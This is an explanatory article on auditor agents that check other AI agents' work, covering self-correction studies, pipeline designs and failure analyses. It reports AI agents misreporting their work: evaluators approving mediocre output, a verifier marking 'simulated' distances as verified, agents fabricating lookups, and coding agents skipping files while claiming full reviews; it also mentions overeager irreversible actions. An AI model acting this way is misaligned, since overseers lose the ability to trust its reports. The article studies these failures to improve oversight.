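# Auditor agents: how AI agents check each other's work, what they record, and what happens when the checker fails

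## What is an auditor agent, and why use one?

An auditor agent is an AI agent that judges the output of another AI agent, called the worker agent. The worker agent might produce code, a mathematical proof or a report, which the auditor reads and either accepts or objects to. Auditor agents are also called verifiers, reviewers, critics or judges. Developers add them because language models make mistakes in text that looks fluent and finished, and a person who has to check every line by hand saves little time by using agents.

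A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model. The harness controls what text the model receives at each step (the model's context), runs the searches or programs that the model's output calls for, and returns the results. The model inside an agent is called its base model. Two agents can share a base model and differ only in their instructions.

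### A pipeline of three agents

Suppose an investment firm wants a one-page report on a retailer. A researcher agent searches the retailer's published accounts and saves its revenue to a file, $40 million in 2024 and $46 million in 2025. A writer agent reads the file and drafts the report, which states that revenue grew by 15 percent. An auditor agent reads the draft, and the report goes to the client only if the auditor accepts it.

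The researcher and the writer are worker agents. The whole chain is a pipeline, and a handoff is any point where one agent's output becomes another's input. The auditor's check is a gate because the pipeline can't continue until the draft passes. In a developer guide to multi-agent systems, OpenAI describes a similar setup for financial analysis, with separate agents for the wider economy, the company's fundamentals and quantitative signals.

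If the retailer has since restated its 2024 revenue as $42 million and the researcher agent copied the older number, the writer's sentence is false, even though the writer did its arithmetic correctly on the file it received. Growth was really about 9.5 percent.

### Misses and false alarms

It is a miss if the auditor accepts the page with the wrong growth rate, and a false alarm if it objects to a correct sentence. Both happen routinely. Language models used as proof checkers overlook many errors and report some that do not exist, according to a 2026 Nature feature on AI in mathematics.

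Two standard measures correspond to the two mistakes. Recall is the share of faults that the auditor catches, so it falls with every miss. Precision is the share of the auditor's objections that are right, so it falls with every false alarm. Say a longer report contains 100 claims, of which 10 are faulty, and the auditor objects to 12 claims, 8 of them rightly. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67 percent. Both measures are needed, because an auditor that objected to all 100 claims would have perfect recall but a precision of 10 percent.

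Precision also depends on how often the worker makes mistakes. If the same auditor checks a better report, with one faulty claim in 100, and objects to sound claims at the same rate as before (4 in 90), it will raise between four and five false alarms on average and catch at most one real error, so most of its objections will be wrong.

A false alarm can introduce an error, because a worker that obeys a mistaken objection may replace a true sentence with a false one. This harm is easy to underrate because a miss reaches the client, while a false alarm seems only to add another round of work. False alarms are also hard to avoid where a task has many acceptable answers. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write programs that check other agents' work, explains that a solver needs one valid solution, while a verifier has to accept all the valid ones and reject the rest. In one of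 its examples, a checking program rejected a permitted read-only query because the agent that wrote the program had left the necessary tool off a list of allowed tools.

### Checking can be easier than producing

The basic argument for auditors is that checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. People who could not complete a sudoku can still confirm that a finished one obeys the rules. Computer science has a large class of similar problems, for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution but nobody knows a quick way to find one.

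Something similar holds for plain facts. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (*The Future of Facts*, 2026) trained open models from four developers on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to tell whether a stated fact was correct before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated material also damaged their ability to produce the facts more than their ability to recognise them. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the difference between a person recalling a name and picking it from a list.

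The argument is stronger for objections than for approvals. An auditor can refute the retailer report by finding one wrong figure, but it has to check every figure before it has good reason to accept the report. For some tasks, checking is no easier than producing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that producing an answer gets easier as the number of correct answers grows, because the producer needs only one of them, while the checker must still be able to tell whether any given answer is correct.

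Davidson and colleagues also found that after they retrained their models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked for it. But when asked to verify answers, the models confirmed both the new one and the old one. An auditor that relied on its memory could likewise accept both $40 million and $42 million for the restated revenue.

### Asking the worker to check itself

Even if checking is easier than producing, a model doesn't necessarily improve its work by reviewing it without an auditor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on that year's models. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using the review, with no outside information at any step. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school-level word problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round and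 to 89.0 percent after two.

Earlier studies had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of those gains to the use of the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not spoil an answer that was already right. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5 percent. They also had three copies of an older model debate one another, which reached 83.0 percent after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2 percent. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

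Those models are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models. On logic puzzles, where a model can check a proposed solution against explicit conditions, a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1 percent of cases. On harder sets of reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the gains were smaller, and for some models the second pass changed more than 8 percent of the answers from right to wrong.

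Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, covered 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading-comprehension test, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang also writes out the arithmetic behind such results. Let *a* be the share of answers that were right at first, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *h* the share of right answers that it overturns. Then

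change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

If a model is right 95 percent of the time, and revision repairs 40 percent of its errors but overturns 3 percent of its correct answers, the model gains 2 percentage points of accuracy and loses 2.85. Revision therefore lowers its accuracy by 0.85 points. The same formula applies to a worker that obeys an auditor, so a strong worker needs an auditor with very few false alarms.

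In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave human annotators and five models the same questions twice, showing them their first answers the second time. The people improved on all three tasks, but no model did so consistently. Tao and colleagues argue that a model which receives no new information on the second pass is in effect answering again from scratch. When models revised each other's ratings of film reviews, they mostly made the ratings worse. This result raises doubts about using an auditor that has no information the first model lacked.

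### What separation changes

A separate auditor has no commitment to the answer it checks. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) isolated this effect by presenting the same planted error as either the user's writing or the model's own. Across 14 models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, models recovered from the error only about a third as often when it was presented as their own. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, which shows that the models were able to spot it.

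Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found much the same when they moved a wrong claim, without changing a character, from a model's private reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or a memory store. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective of these sources made the model openly reject the claim more often, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often already worked out the right result without mentioning the wrong step. Moving the claim is therefore no use to a worker agent, but it helps an auditor, whose job is to name the error.

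Tests with planted errors overstate how well the method works, though. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them to the same models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them.

Builders of proof-writing systems nevertheless report that separation helps in practice. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with separate parts for generating, verifying and revising a proof. They observed that when a model sees the finished solution without the reasoning behind it, it recognises flaws it had overlooked while writing. They guess that training may reward a model for bluffing, or that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to its own conclusion. *QED* (2026) describes another such system, whose developers split the prover and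 verifier into separate agents after a shared context had produced circular arguments.

There is less controlled evidence that a clean context helps on its own. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs. Review in a fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session was small enough to be due to chance.

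An auditor is also easier to instruct because its job is narrower. The writer agent has to choose, phrase and arrange material, while the auditor can use its whole context to check whether each figure matches its source. An engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw this with agents that build software. When asked to grade their own work, the agents praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, and in early runs it would find a real problem and then talk itself into approving the work. The engineer corrected this by rewriting the evaluator's instructions over several rounds, which was far easier than making the builder agent self-critical. When a stronger model arrived, the evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the builder could now handle reliably alone, but it stayed useful for harder ones.

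Splitting the checking between agents can narrow each agent's job further. Liu reports that three recent models found no error in a number-theory paper over 12 rounds of review, while OSVerify, a system running on an older model, found one. One OSVerify agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, so the first can raise some false alarms because the second removes them. This is a single case, and Liu selected it to present systems from Liu's own group.

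A worker can be trained to judge its own output better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) began with the usual problem that their proof-writing model labelled its proofs correct when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They then rewarded the model in training for accurately reporting faults. The final model both wrote and verified proofs, and it typically identified the real gaps in proofs it could not complete.

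### Two agents, one model

People used second checkers long before AI. Accountants separate duties so that the clerk who records a payment cannot also approve it. Factories employ inspectors who did not make the parts they examine. Engineers of safety-critical software have had separate teams write the same program from one specification, hoping that the teams would not all make the same mistake.

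In these cases the checker is somebody else, but an auditor agent often runs on the same model as the agent it checks. All three parts of Aletheia use a Gemini base model, and Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator all run on Claude. *QED* describes a trial in which the prover and the verifier both used GPT-5.5. According to Nature, some mathematicians paste a chatbot's proof back into the same chatbot and tell it to find the errors.

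A fresh context and sceptical instructions can free such an auditor from the worker's commitment to an answer, but it still has the same knowledge and habits of reasoning. If the researcher agent accepted the $40 million figure because its base model tends to trust the first table it finds, an auditor on that base model may open the same accounts, stop at the same table and confirm the figure. The client would then have little more reason to believe the figure than before the audit.

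## How is checking arranged among agents?

Whatever model an auditor runs on, the developer must decide what it reads, whether its objection can stop the work, and what happens after it objects. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building verification into agents, points out that a verdict binds an agent only if the controller, the program that runs the agent, stops after a rejection.

The checker can also be an ordinary program, such as a test suite, instead of an agent. This kind of check is deterministic, meaning it gives the same verdict every time. It takes very little compute, but as *VReAct* notes, it passes any output that is wrong in a way its rule does not cover. A language model can judge questions that no rule covers, but it takes more compute and is less consistent. Most of the systems below use both.

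### Gates at the end and at every handoff

The simplest arrangement has one auditor at the end of the pipeline. In the retailer example, the auditor reads the finished page and can hold it back from the client. By that stage, the text gives a growth rate calculated from the outdated revenue figure rather than the figure itself, so an auditor that sees only the page can't tell that anything is wrong.

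The alternative is to check the work at every handoff, for example by comparing the researcher's file with the published accounts before the writer opens it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested both arrangements on a pipeline of four agents. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher's output, shifting dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent, and asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims after each stage. It flagged 72.0 percent of the altered figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9 percent in the final report.

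They then tested a deterministic check at different points in the pipeline. With no check, 60.7 percent of the false figures survived to the end. A check on the final report lowered that to 58.4 percent, and checks at all three handoffs lowered it to 16.2 percent. The check right after the researcher caught 75.4 percent of the false figures, nearly as many as the 76.9 percent caught by all three checks together.

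This comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checking. The end check could detect errors but could not send the report back, while the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent. An end check that could return the report to the researcher would presumably have done better. The decline in GPT-4o's detection rate is better evidence, because the same model checked for the same errors at every stage. The deterministic checks also compared the figures with reference values, which a working pipeline has only if somebody supplies them or the check can open the sources.

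The handoff checks made the reports read slightly worse, with an average internal consistency rating of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the end check. In 87 of 266 interventions, the check removed a false figure but the next agent did not add the right one, leaving a gap in the report. The rater did not know the true figures, so it could score a smooth report based on a false figure above an accurate one with a gap.

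A gate can also keep an agent from finishing its work. In one experiment in *Vestrum* (2026), an agent had to work out rules from its observations, and a gate blocked any draft rule that contradicted a logged observation. With this gate alone, the agent committed to an answer in only 2 of 6 runs. In the other four, it could not write a rule that passed. The gate could reject wrong rules but did little to help the agent find the right one.

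Some checks happen before an agent acts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit project files and run local commands. It used to need the user's permission for anything outside, such as most network requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewer agent that now decides these requests, weighing the user's intent, the security policy and the likely harm. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the 7 denials, Codex found a safer way to proceed 4 times and stopped to ask the user 3 times. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations that the user had not asked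 for. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. It has approved commands that it should have stopped, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

### Loops of review and revision

Codex could recover from most of those denials because each came with a reason. Many systems build on this with a loop in which the auditor returns its objections, the worker revises, and the auditor reads the new version. Anthropic describes a system for building software that works this way, with planner, builder and evaluator agents.

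A checking loop needs a rule for when to stop, because an auditor can nearly always find something else to criticise. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for financial analysis that sets the standard in advance. A planner agent turns the user's request into a plan with explicit acceptance criteria, and work starts only after the user approves the plan. Writer agents then produce code, which runs on the data, and separate critic agents judge the code, charts and final output against the criteria. Each critic can veto work in its own area, and the other agents cannot outvote it.

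After a veto, the same team tries again under the same plan. If the rejections continue, the system refers the problem to the user, who can change the plan. The writers and critics run on models from different providers, in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report on 522 sessions with real users. In 130 of them, the work passed at the first attempt. Retries prompted by the code critic fixed another 337, and those prompted by the chart critic fixed 7. The output critic fixed 7 of the remaining 48. Users rejected the results of the other 41, or 7.9 percent of all sessions.

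Users accepted the results in the other 92.1 percent, but some may still have been wrong, because a session counts as a success even when the critics and the user all miss an error. A critic's objection to sound code is also counted as an error caught. The team could not measure these false alarms, because nobody had recorded whether the code was right before a critic demanded changes. They expect critics that reject sound work to approve it after a few more rounds, although those rounds could also spoil it.

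Retries consumed 38.6 percent of the credits charged in the 392 sessions that needed any, adding about 63 percent to the cost of the first attempts. The 109 sessions that needed six or more extra rounds used 68 percent of all the credits spent on retries. The team also ran one small accounting task repeatedly to compare a single agent with the full system. The single agent found the right discrepancy in 6 of 10 runs, taking one to two minutes per run, and the full system found it in 18 of 20, taking about four minutes per run.

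### Finders, then testers

In a simple loop, the auditor both searches for faults and decides which are real. Some developers give these jobs to different agents, as in OSVerify, so that the agents that search for faults can report anything suspicious.

Anthropic released a system of this type, Code Review, in March 2026. When a developer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a body of software, several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel. Each looks for a different class of problem, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. A second stage checks the problems they report against how the code behaves and filters out false alarms. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts each as a comment on the relevant line of code.

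According to Anthropic's documentation, Code Review always reports a neutral result to GitHub, the site that hosts the code, so the developer can merge the change whatever the agents found. The same is true if the review crashes or runs out of time. A person still decides whether to approve the change. A team that wants to block merges automatically can write a script that reads the number of important findings and blocks the merge unless it is zero.

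After a finding, the developer fixes the code and uploads it again. If the team has set reviews to run after every upload, the next review closes the comment once the problem is gone. Repeated reviews can drag on, and a one-line fix may reach a seventh round over matters of style, so Anthropic suggests instructing the agents to report only important problems after the first round.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives figures from the company's own use, where the system reviews nearly every pull request:

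| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, before Code Review | 16% |
| Pull requests with substantive review comments, with Code Review | 54% |
| Changes over 1,000 lines | 84% have findings, 7.5 on average |
| Changes under 50 lines | 31% have findings, 0.5 on average |
| Findings that engineers marked incorrect | under 1% |
| Average time per review | about 20 minutes |
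| Average price per review | $15–25 |

The share of disputed findings suggests high precision, but it probably understates the false alarms because an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. None of the figures measures recall, the share of actual bugs that the agents caught. Anthropic describes individual catches, including a single-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have noticed the problem.

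The price is per review, so a team that has every upload reviewed would pay $75 to $125 for a change uploaded five times.

The second stage is more convincing when it includes a test. *Mjolnir* (2026) looks for security flaws in hardware designs and in firmware, the low-level software built into devices. A reviewer agent first examines each reported flaw. If the reviewer leaves the finding open, another agent writes a program to demonstrate the flaw and runs it in the project's own test system. The reviewer then inspects the program and its output. It can close the finding at either review, and closed findings go no further.

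### Voting panels

In a panel, several auditors judge the same output separately, and a rule combines their verdicts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a panel in the first release of its bug finder, Bugbot. Bugbot reviewed each code change in eight passes, with the parts of the change in a different random order each time. It then merged similar reports, dropped any bug that only one pass had found, and gave the rest to another model to catch false alarms.

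The number of objections needed to block an output determines how the panel trades misses against false alarms. Suppose that three auditors each object to 80 percent of faulty outputs and 10 percent of sound ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The panel then blocks:

| Objections needed | Faulty outputs blocked | Sound outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Two | 89.6% | 2.8% |
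| Three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

With a majority rule, the panel does better than a single auditor on both counts. Letting any one auditor block the work suits tasks where misses are very harmful and someone has time to examine the false alarms. Real panels gain less than these figures suggest because their members often make the same mistake. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Kurni, 2026) points out that a large majority may reflect a single error, for example when several agents rely on one wrong source.

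*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose among several agents' answers without counting votes. Its system, AgentAuditor, splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches where the agents disagree. At each split, an auditor sees the shared reasoning and the next few steps of each branch, and picks the branch with better support. If the auditor is unsure, the system keeps several branches open and compares the complete solutions at the end.

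Suppose three agents calculate the retailer's growth from $40 million and a fourth uses the restated $42 million. A majority vote would produce the first three agents' answer, 15 percent. An auditor that compared the two starting figures might choose the right one if it could see which was current.

Yang and colleagues tested AgentAuditor on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, using five existing systems in which several agents work on the same question. Average accuracy was 2.7 to 3.6 percentage points higher than with a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, AgentAuditor chose the right answer for 65 percent of questions in a set of school-level problems and 82 percent in a set of competition problems. But it also overturned about 3 percent of correct majorities in the first set and 8 percent in the second. It used about 970 tokens (word fragments)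 per question, compared with 1,760 for a judge that read every solution in full.

These experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. On the school-level problems, the method beat voting by 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest, so the benefit may be small for today's leading models. The method also cannot catch a wrong step that all the agents take, because the tree has no branch at that point.

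### Junior auditors and a senior

A system can also give more attention to cases where its auditors disagree. In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this to check the numbers in company filings. In their example, a filing reports total assets of 100, but the two components of that total, 60 and 45, add up to 105.

Two junior auditors investigate each case. One starts from the accounting rules and looks for the facts they govern, and the other starts from the reported facts. Both use deterministic checks for the arithmetic, and the controller normally refuses a junior's report until that junior has run the required checks. If the juniors agree on the verdict and on which rules the filing breaks, the investigation ends. If they disagree, a senior auditor reads their reports and tells them what to look at again, for up to three rounds. The senior has no tools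 and does not give the final verdict, which comes from a formula that combines the juniors' reports.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 known violations. A case counted as solved only if the system gave both the reported number and the number the rules implied. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the base model for all three auditors, the system solved 87.7 percent, and a single agent with the same tools solved 68.6 percent. But the deterministic checks alone, with no language model, solved 86.7 percent. Across six base models, the system did better than the checks alone with two, tied with one and did worse with three.

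The advantage over a single agent also depends on which agent works alone. The single agent in that comparison started from the facts. On a sample of 300 cases, the junior that starts from the rules scored 88.3 percent alone, almost the same as the full system's 88.7 percent. When the juniors ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the senior rarely had anything to do, because they disagreed on only 8 of the 1,000 cases. With a weaker model, Qwen3.6-27B, they disagreed on 418.

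The agents were more useful where the deterministic checks had gaps. In another comparison, the team narrowed one check and either allowed or forbade the agents to report violations that the checks had missed. Allowing these reports raised accuracy from 69.7 to 84.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 68.3 to 59.7 percent with Qwen3.6-27B. Since every test case was a violation, the results do not show how often the system would object to a filing with no violations.

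### A solver and a refuter

An auditor asked for a balanced opinion may accept an answer too easily. Some systems therefore pair the agent that proposes an answer with another agent whose only job is to refute it.

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used refuters to filter reports of software flaws. Maintainers now need such filtering because they receive so many plausible but false reports written with AI. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its reward programme for bug reports after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent.

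In Agarwal's system, several agents search different parts of a program for flaws. For each suspected flaw, one agent then argues that it is real and two argue that it is not. The two refuters see the claim but not the advocate's reasoning, so the advocate's framing cannot sway them. A suspected flaw passes only if the advocate makes a plausible case and neither refuter finds a reason in the code to reject it. Those that pass go through a second, larger round, then a practical test and a review by a critic from another model family.

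Over 31 days the system rejected about 79 percent of roughly 171 candidates. Agarwal developed the procedure along the way and did not test it with individual stages removed, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed. Unanimous verdicts were sometimes wrong. Ten reviewers endorsed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that did not exist, and only a practical test exposed the error. In another case, all the refuters rejected a finding that was later revived and officially registered as a vulnerability.

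*STELLAR COLOSSEUM* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google that uses refuters to help write long mathematical proofs. The system first explores possible strategies and looks for flaws in each. When a strategy seems solid enough, an agent divides the proof into sections and lists which sections depend on which. Solver agents then write candidates for each section. Each candidate is paired with a refuter, which sees the problem, the proof so far and the proposed text. The refuter is told to find defects and leave repairs to other agents. Another agent combines the best candidates, keeping the objections attached. If a section fails its review, the solvers use the criticism to try again, and the system keeps the finished work in other sections.

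A global verifier then reads the assembled proof from beginning to end, because sections that look sound individually may use a term in different senses or together leave out a case. The verifier combines several independent reviews, and one concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviews approve it. After a rejection, the system repairs the affected sections or, if the whole approach has failed, goes back to looking for a strategy.

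On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 research-level theorems from theoretical computer science, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3 percent by itself and 54.0 percent within Colosseum. A second run, with Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 55.0 percent. Lin and colleagues then used a panel to choose between the two proofs of each theorem. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote eight separate critiques of the Gemini 3.1 Pro proof, and the system submitted that proof if at least five critiques ended in approval, and the Flash proof otherwise. This raised the score to 71.0 percent, close to the 77.3 percent that perfect choices would have achieved. GPT-5.6 Pro scored 68.0 percent without Colosseum.

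Colosseum makes many more attempts than a single model call does, and Lin and colleagues did not run it without refuters, so their results do not show how much of the improvement comes from refutation. A refuter's failure to find an error is weak evidence that a proof is right, and software can sometimes provide a stronger test. On 222 competitive programming problems, Colosseum solved 213 by reasoning alone and 218 when it could also run its programs.

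### What each design buys

| Design | Who can block | What it buys | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at the end | The final auditor | One check on everything the client will see | The evidence for an early error may be gone |
| Gate at every handoff | The auditor at each handoff | Catches a wrong fact before other work depends on it | More places for work to get stuck |
| Review and revision | The auditor, until the loop ends | Repairs faults as well as finding them | False alarms can spoil sound work, and long loops are expensive |
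| Finders, then testers | The testers can drop a finding; a person or a gate decides on the work | A wide search with few false alarms | Nobody tests a fault that no finder reported |
| Voting panel | A set number of auditors | Evens out one auditor's slips | An error that most members share wins the vote |
| Juniors and a senior | The formula or senior that settles the case | Extra effort goes to disputed cases | Nobody looks again when the juniors agree on a wrong verdict |
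| Solver and refuter | A refuter with a specific defect | Detailed objections that a solver can act on | Refuters may reject sound work, and their silence proves little |

Developers can combine these designs, as Colosseum does, but each added layer has fewer errors left to catch, and those are often the hardest to catch. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues estimate that another critic as effective as their last one would have saved only 6 of the 41 sessions that users rejected. Many of those rejections came from unclear requests or matters of taste, which a critic could not have resolved without asking the user.

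## What must an auditor examine to catch an error?

An auditor can catch only the errors that show in what it reads. In the retailer example, the auditor has to open the retailer's current accounts, which give the restated revenue, because the mistake doesn't show in the finished page or the researcher agent's file.

### Verifiers that approve faulty work

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) collected traces, which are full logs of every message, action and result in a run, from seven multi-agent systems. Experts read a sample of the traces and sorted what went wrong into 14 kinds of failure, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Their agreement when labelling traces reached 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using OpenAI's o1 model, which agreed with the human labels at 0.77 on the same scale, made it practical to label all 1,642 traces.

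Two of the labels concern bad checking. "No or incomplete verification" makes up 8.2 percent of the labelled failures, and "incorrect verification", where a check approved faulty work, makes up 9.1 percent. These shares are rough. *Maat* (2026), a design for checking handoffs with ordinary software, notes that the latest revision of MAST gives different percentages from earlier ones. The shares also understate how much checking matters, since a good auditor could have stopped many of the failures with other labels.

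Cemri and colleagues warn that a verifier is no "silver bullet". In one of their examples, ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company, wrote a faulty chess program. Its verifier confirmed that the program compiled but did not test it against the rules of chess, so the program passed. When the researchers added a step that checked ChatDev's programs against the user's overall objective, task success improved by 15.6 percent. ChatDev already had agents reviewing code, so at least part of that gain presumably came from what the new step examined.

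### Evidence that no agent used

A MAST label describes how a run failed, but not where the error came from or what would have exposed it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for both in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Who&When, a public collection of failures on questions that need web browsing and other tools, supplied 29 runs of the Magentic-One system and 59 of CaptainAgent. The other seven runs came from the MAST collection. A separate copy of Claude read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form. The form covers the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it in the log, any agent that noticed the fault, and the kinds of control that could have caught it.

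Faults in the Who&When runs usually came early, at a median of 18 percent of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67 percent of the run. Of the failures, 42 percent began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26 percent began with a fabrication, such as an invented fact or a report of a lookup that never happened, and 11 percent began with a result that an agent misread or dropped.

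In 68 of the 95 runs (72 percent), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), the evidence reached at least one agent, but no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on. In one of these, a verifier noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

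Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs (31 percent), and in 17 of these the flag came from the agent at fault or the coordinating agent. No response fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. For example, Magentic-One's coordinating agent often noticed that the team was stuck in a loop and made a new plan. The new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

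An auditor therefore has to say which belief is false and check that it has been removed from everywhere the agents store it. If the auditor of the retailer report objects only that the growth rate looks wrong, the writer may rephrase the sentence but leave the $40 million figure in the file, where the next draft could use it again.

### Five origins behind one label

The Claude annotators gave MAST's "incorrect verification" label to 44 runs. The original fault was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handoff in six, a misread result in four, and a defective brief in two. A verifier approved something it should not have in all 44, but the remedy depends on the original fault. Catching a fabricated fact requires checking its source. If a handoff corrupted the task, an auditor can confirm every fact in the answer and still approve an answer to the wrong question.

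Wang, Wen and colleagues also judged which controls could have observed each fault and reached it in time. Several controls could reach the same fault, so they picked the most direct one for each run.

| Control | What it does | Runs it could have reached (of 95) | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the worker did not use | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria at the start | 64 | 17 |
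| Environment check | Compares a belief with the actual files, pages or services | 41 | 17 |
| Stopping rule | Ends a run that is making no progress | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance rule | Rejects stored facts that have no source | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | Puts the work before a person | 31 | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Blocks forbidden actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | Run the product against set conditions | 20 | 8 |
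| Coordination protocol | Governs messages and handoffs between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Information-flow separation | Keeps retrieved text from steering actions | 4 | 1 |

The independent judge covers the most faults, but it was seldom the most direct control. A simple rule against storing claims without a source would have caught most fabrications sooner. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the agent would have repeated the fault after a restore, because the fault lay in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule.

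Some failures came from the harness. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a call from the coordinating agent and ended the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labellers blamed the coordinating agent for 4 of the 25 and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21. An auditor needs the software's error messages as well as the agents' conversation, or it may look for a reasoning mistake behind an answer that didn't come from an agent. This finding is firmer than the rest of the study because it comes from a plain text search of all 184 Who&When logs.

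The other figures depend on Claude's reading, and no person has checked its records. In 59 percent of the Who&When runs, the earliest fault Claude found was within one step of the mistake that human labellers had marked as decisive, although "earliest fault" and "decisive mistake" are defined differently. Model annotators can miss faults. In *MASIF* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled less visible failures in 1,828 runs, and two people then audited 45 of them. Together they found 21 failures that Gemini had missed, but only five of the 21 were found by both.

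The table of controls is even weaker evidence, because Wang, Wen and colleagues did not rerun any system with a control in place. Their annotators also worked on runs already known to have failed, which makes a contradiction easier to recognise than it would be for an auditor working during the run. The study includes no successful runs, which probably contain stray contradictions too, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms an auditor would raise by objecting to every contradiction. Both collections date from 2025, so current agents may make better use of evidence.

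### Tracing claims to their sources

Even with those limits, the fabrications are a good reason to have an auditor trace each claim to its source rather than accept a citation or link as enough. *QED*, the proof-writing system that separates the prover from the verifier, also has a dedicated check on citations. Its developers found that without this check, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs contained errors, even when strong models wrote the proofs. Some of the cited theorems did not exist, and others existed but did not appear in the named source.

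QED's verifier opens each cited source and confirms the title and authors. It then finds the theorem, compares the wording, and checks that the proof meets all of the theorem's conditions. The last check matters because even a real, correctly quoted theorem proves nothing about a case it does not cover. When the developers removed the citation check in one trial, a key step of the proof relied on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes.

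Under the same procedure, the auditor of the retailer report would find each figure in the accounts and look for a later filing that replaces it.

An auditor's account of what it checked is also a claim that needs verifying. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68 percent of runs. In 80 percent of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. A useful verdict therefore lists what the auditor opened and compared, so someone else can confirm the check.

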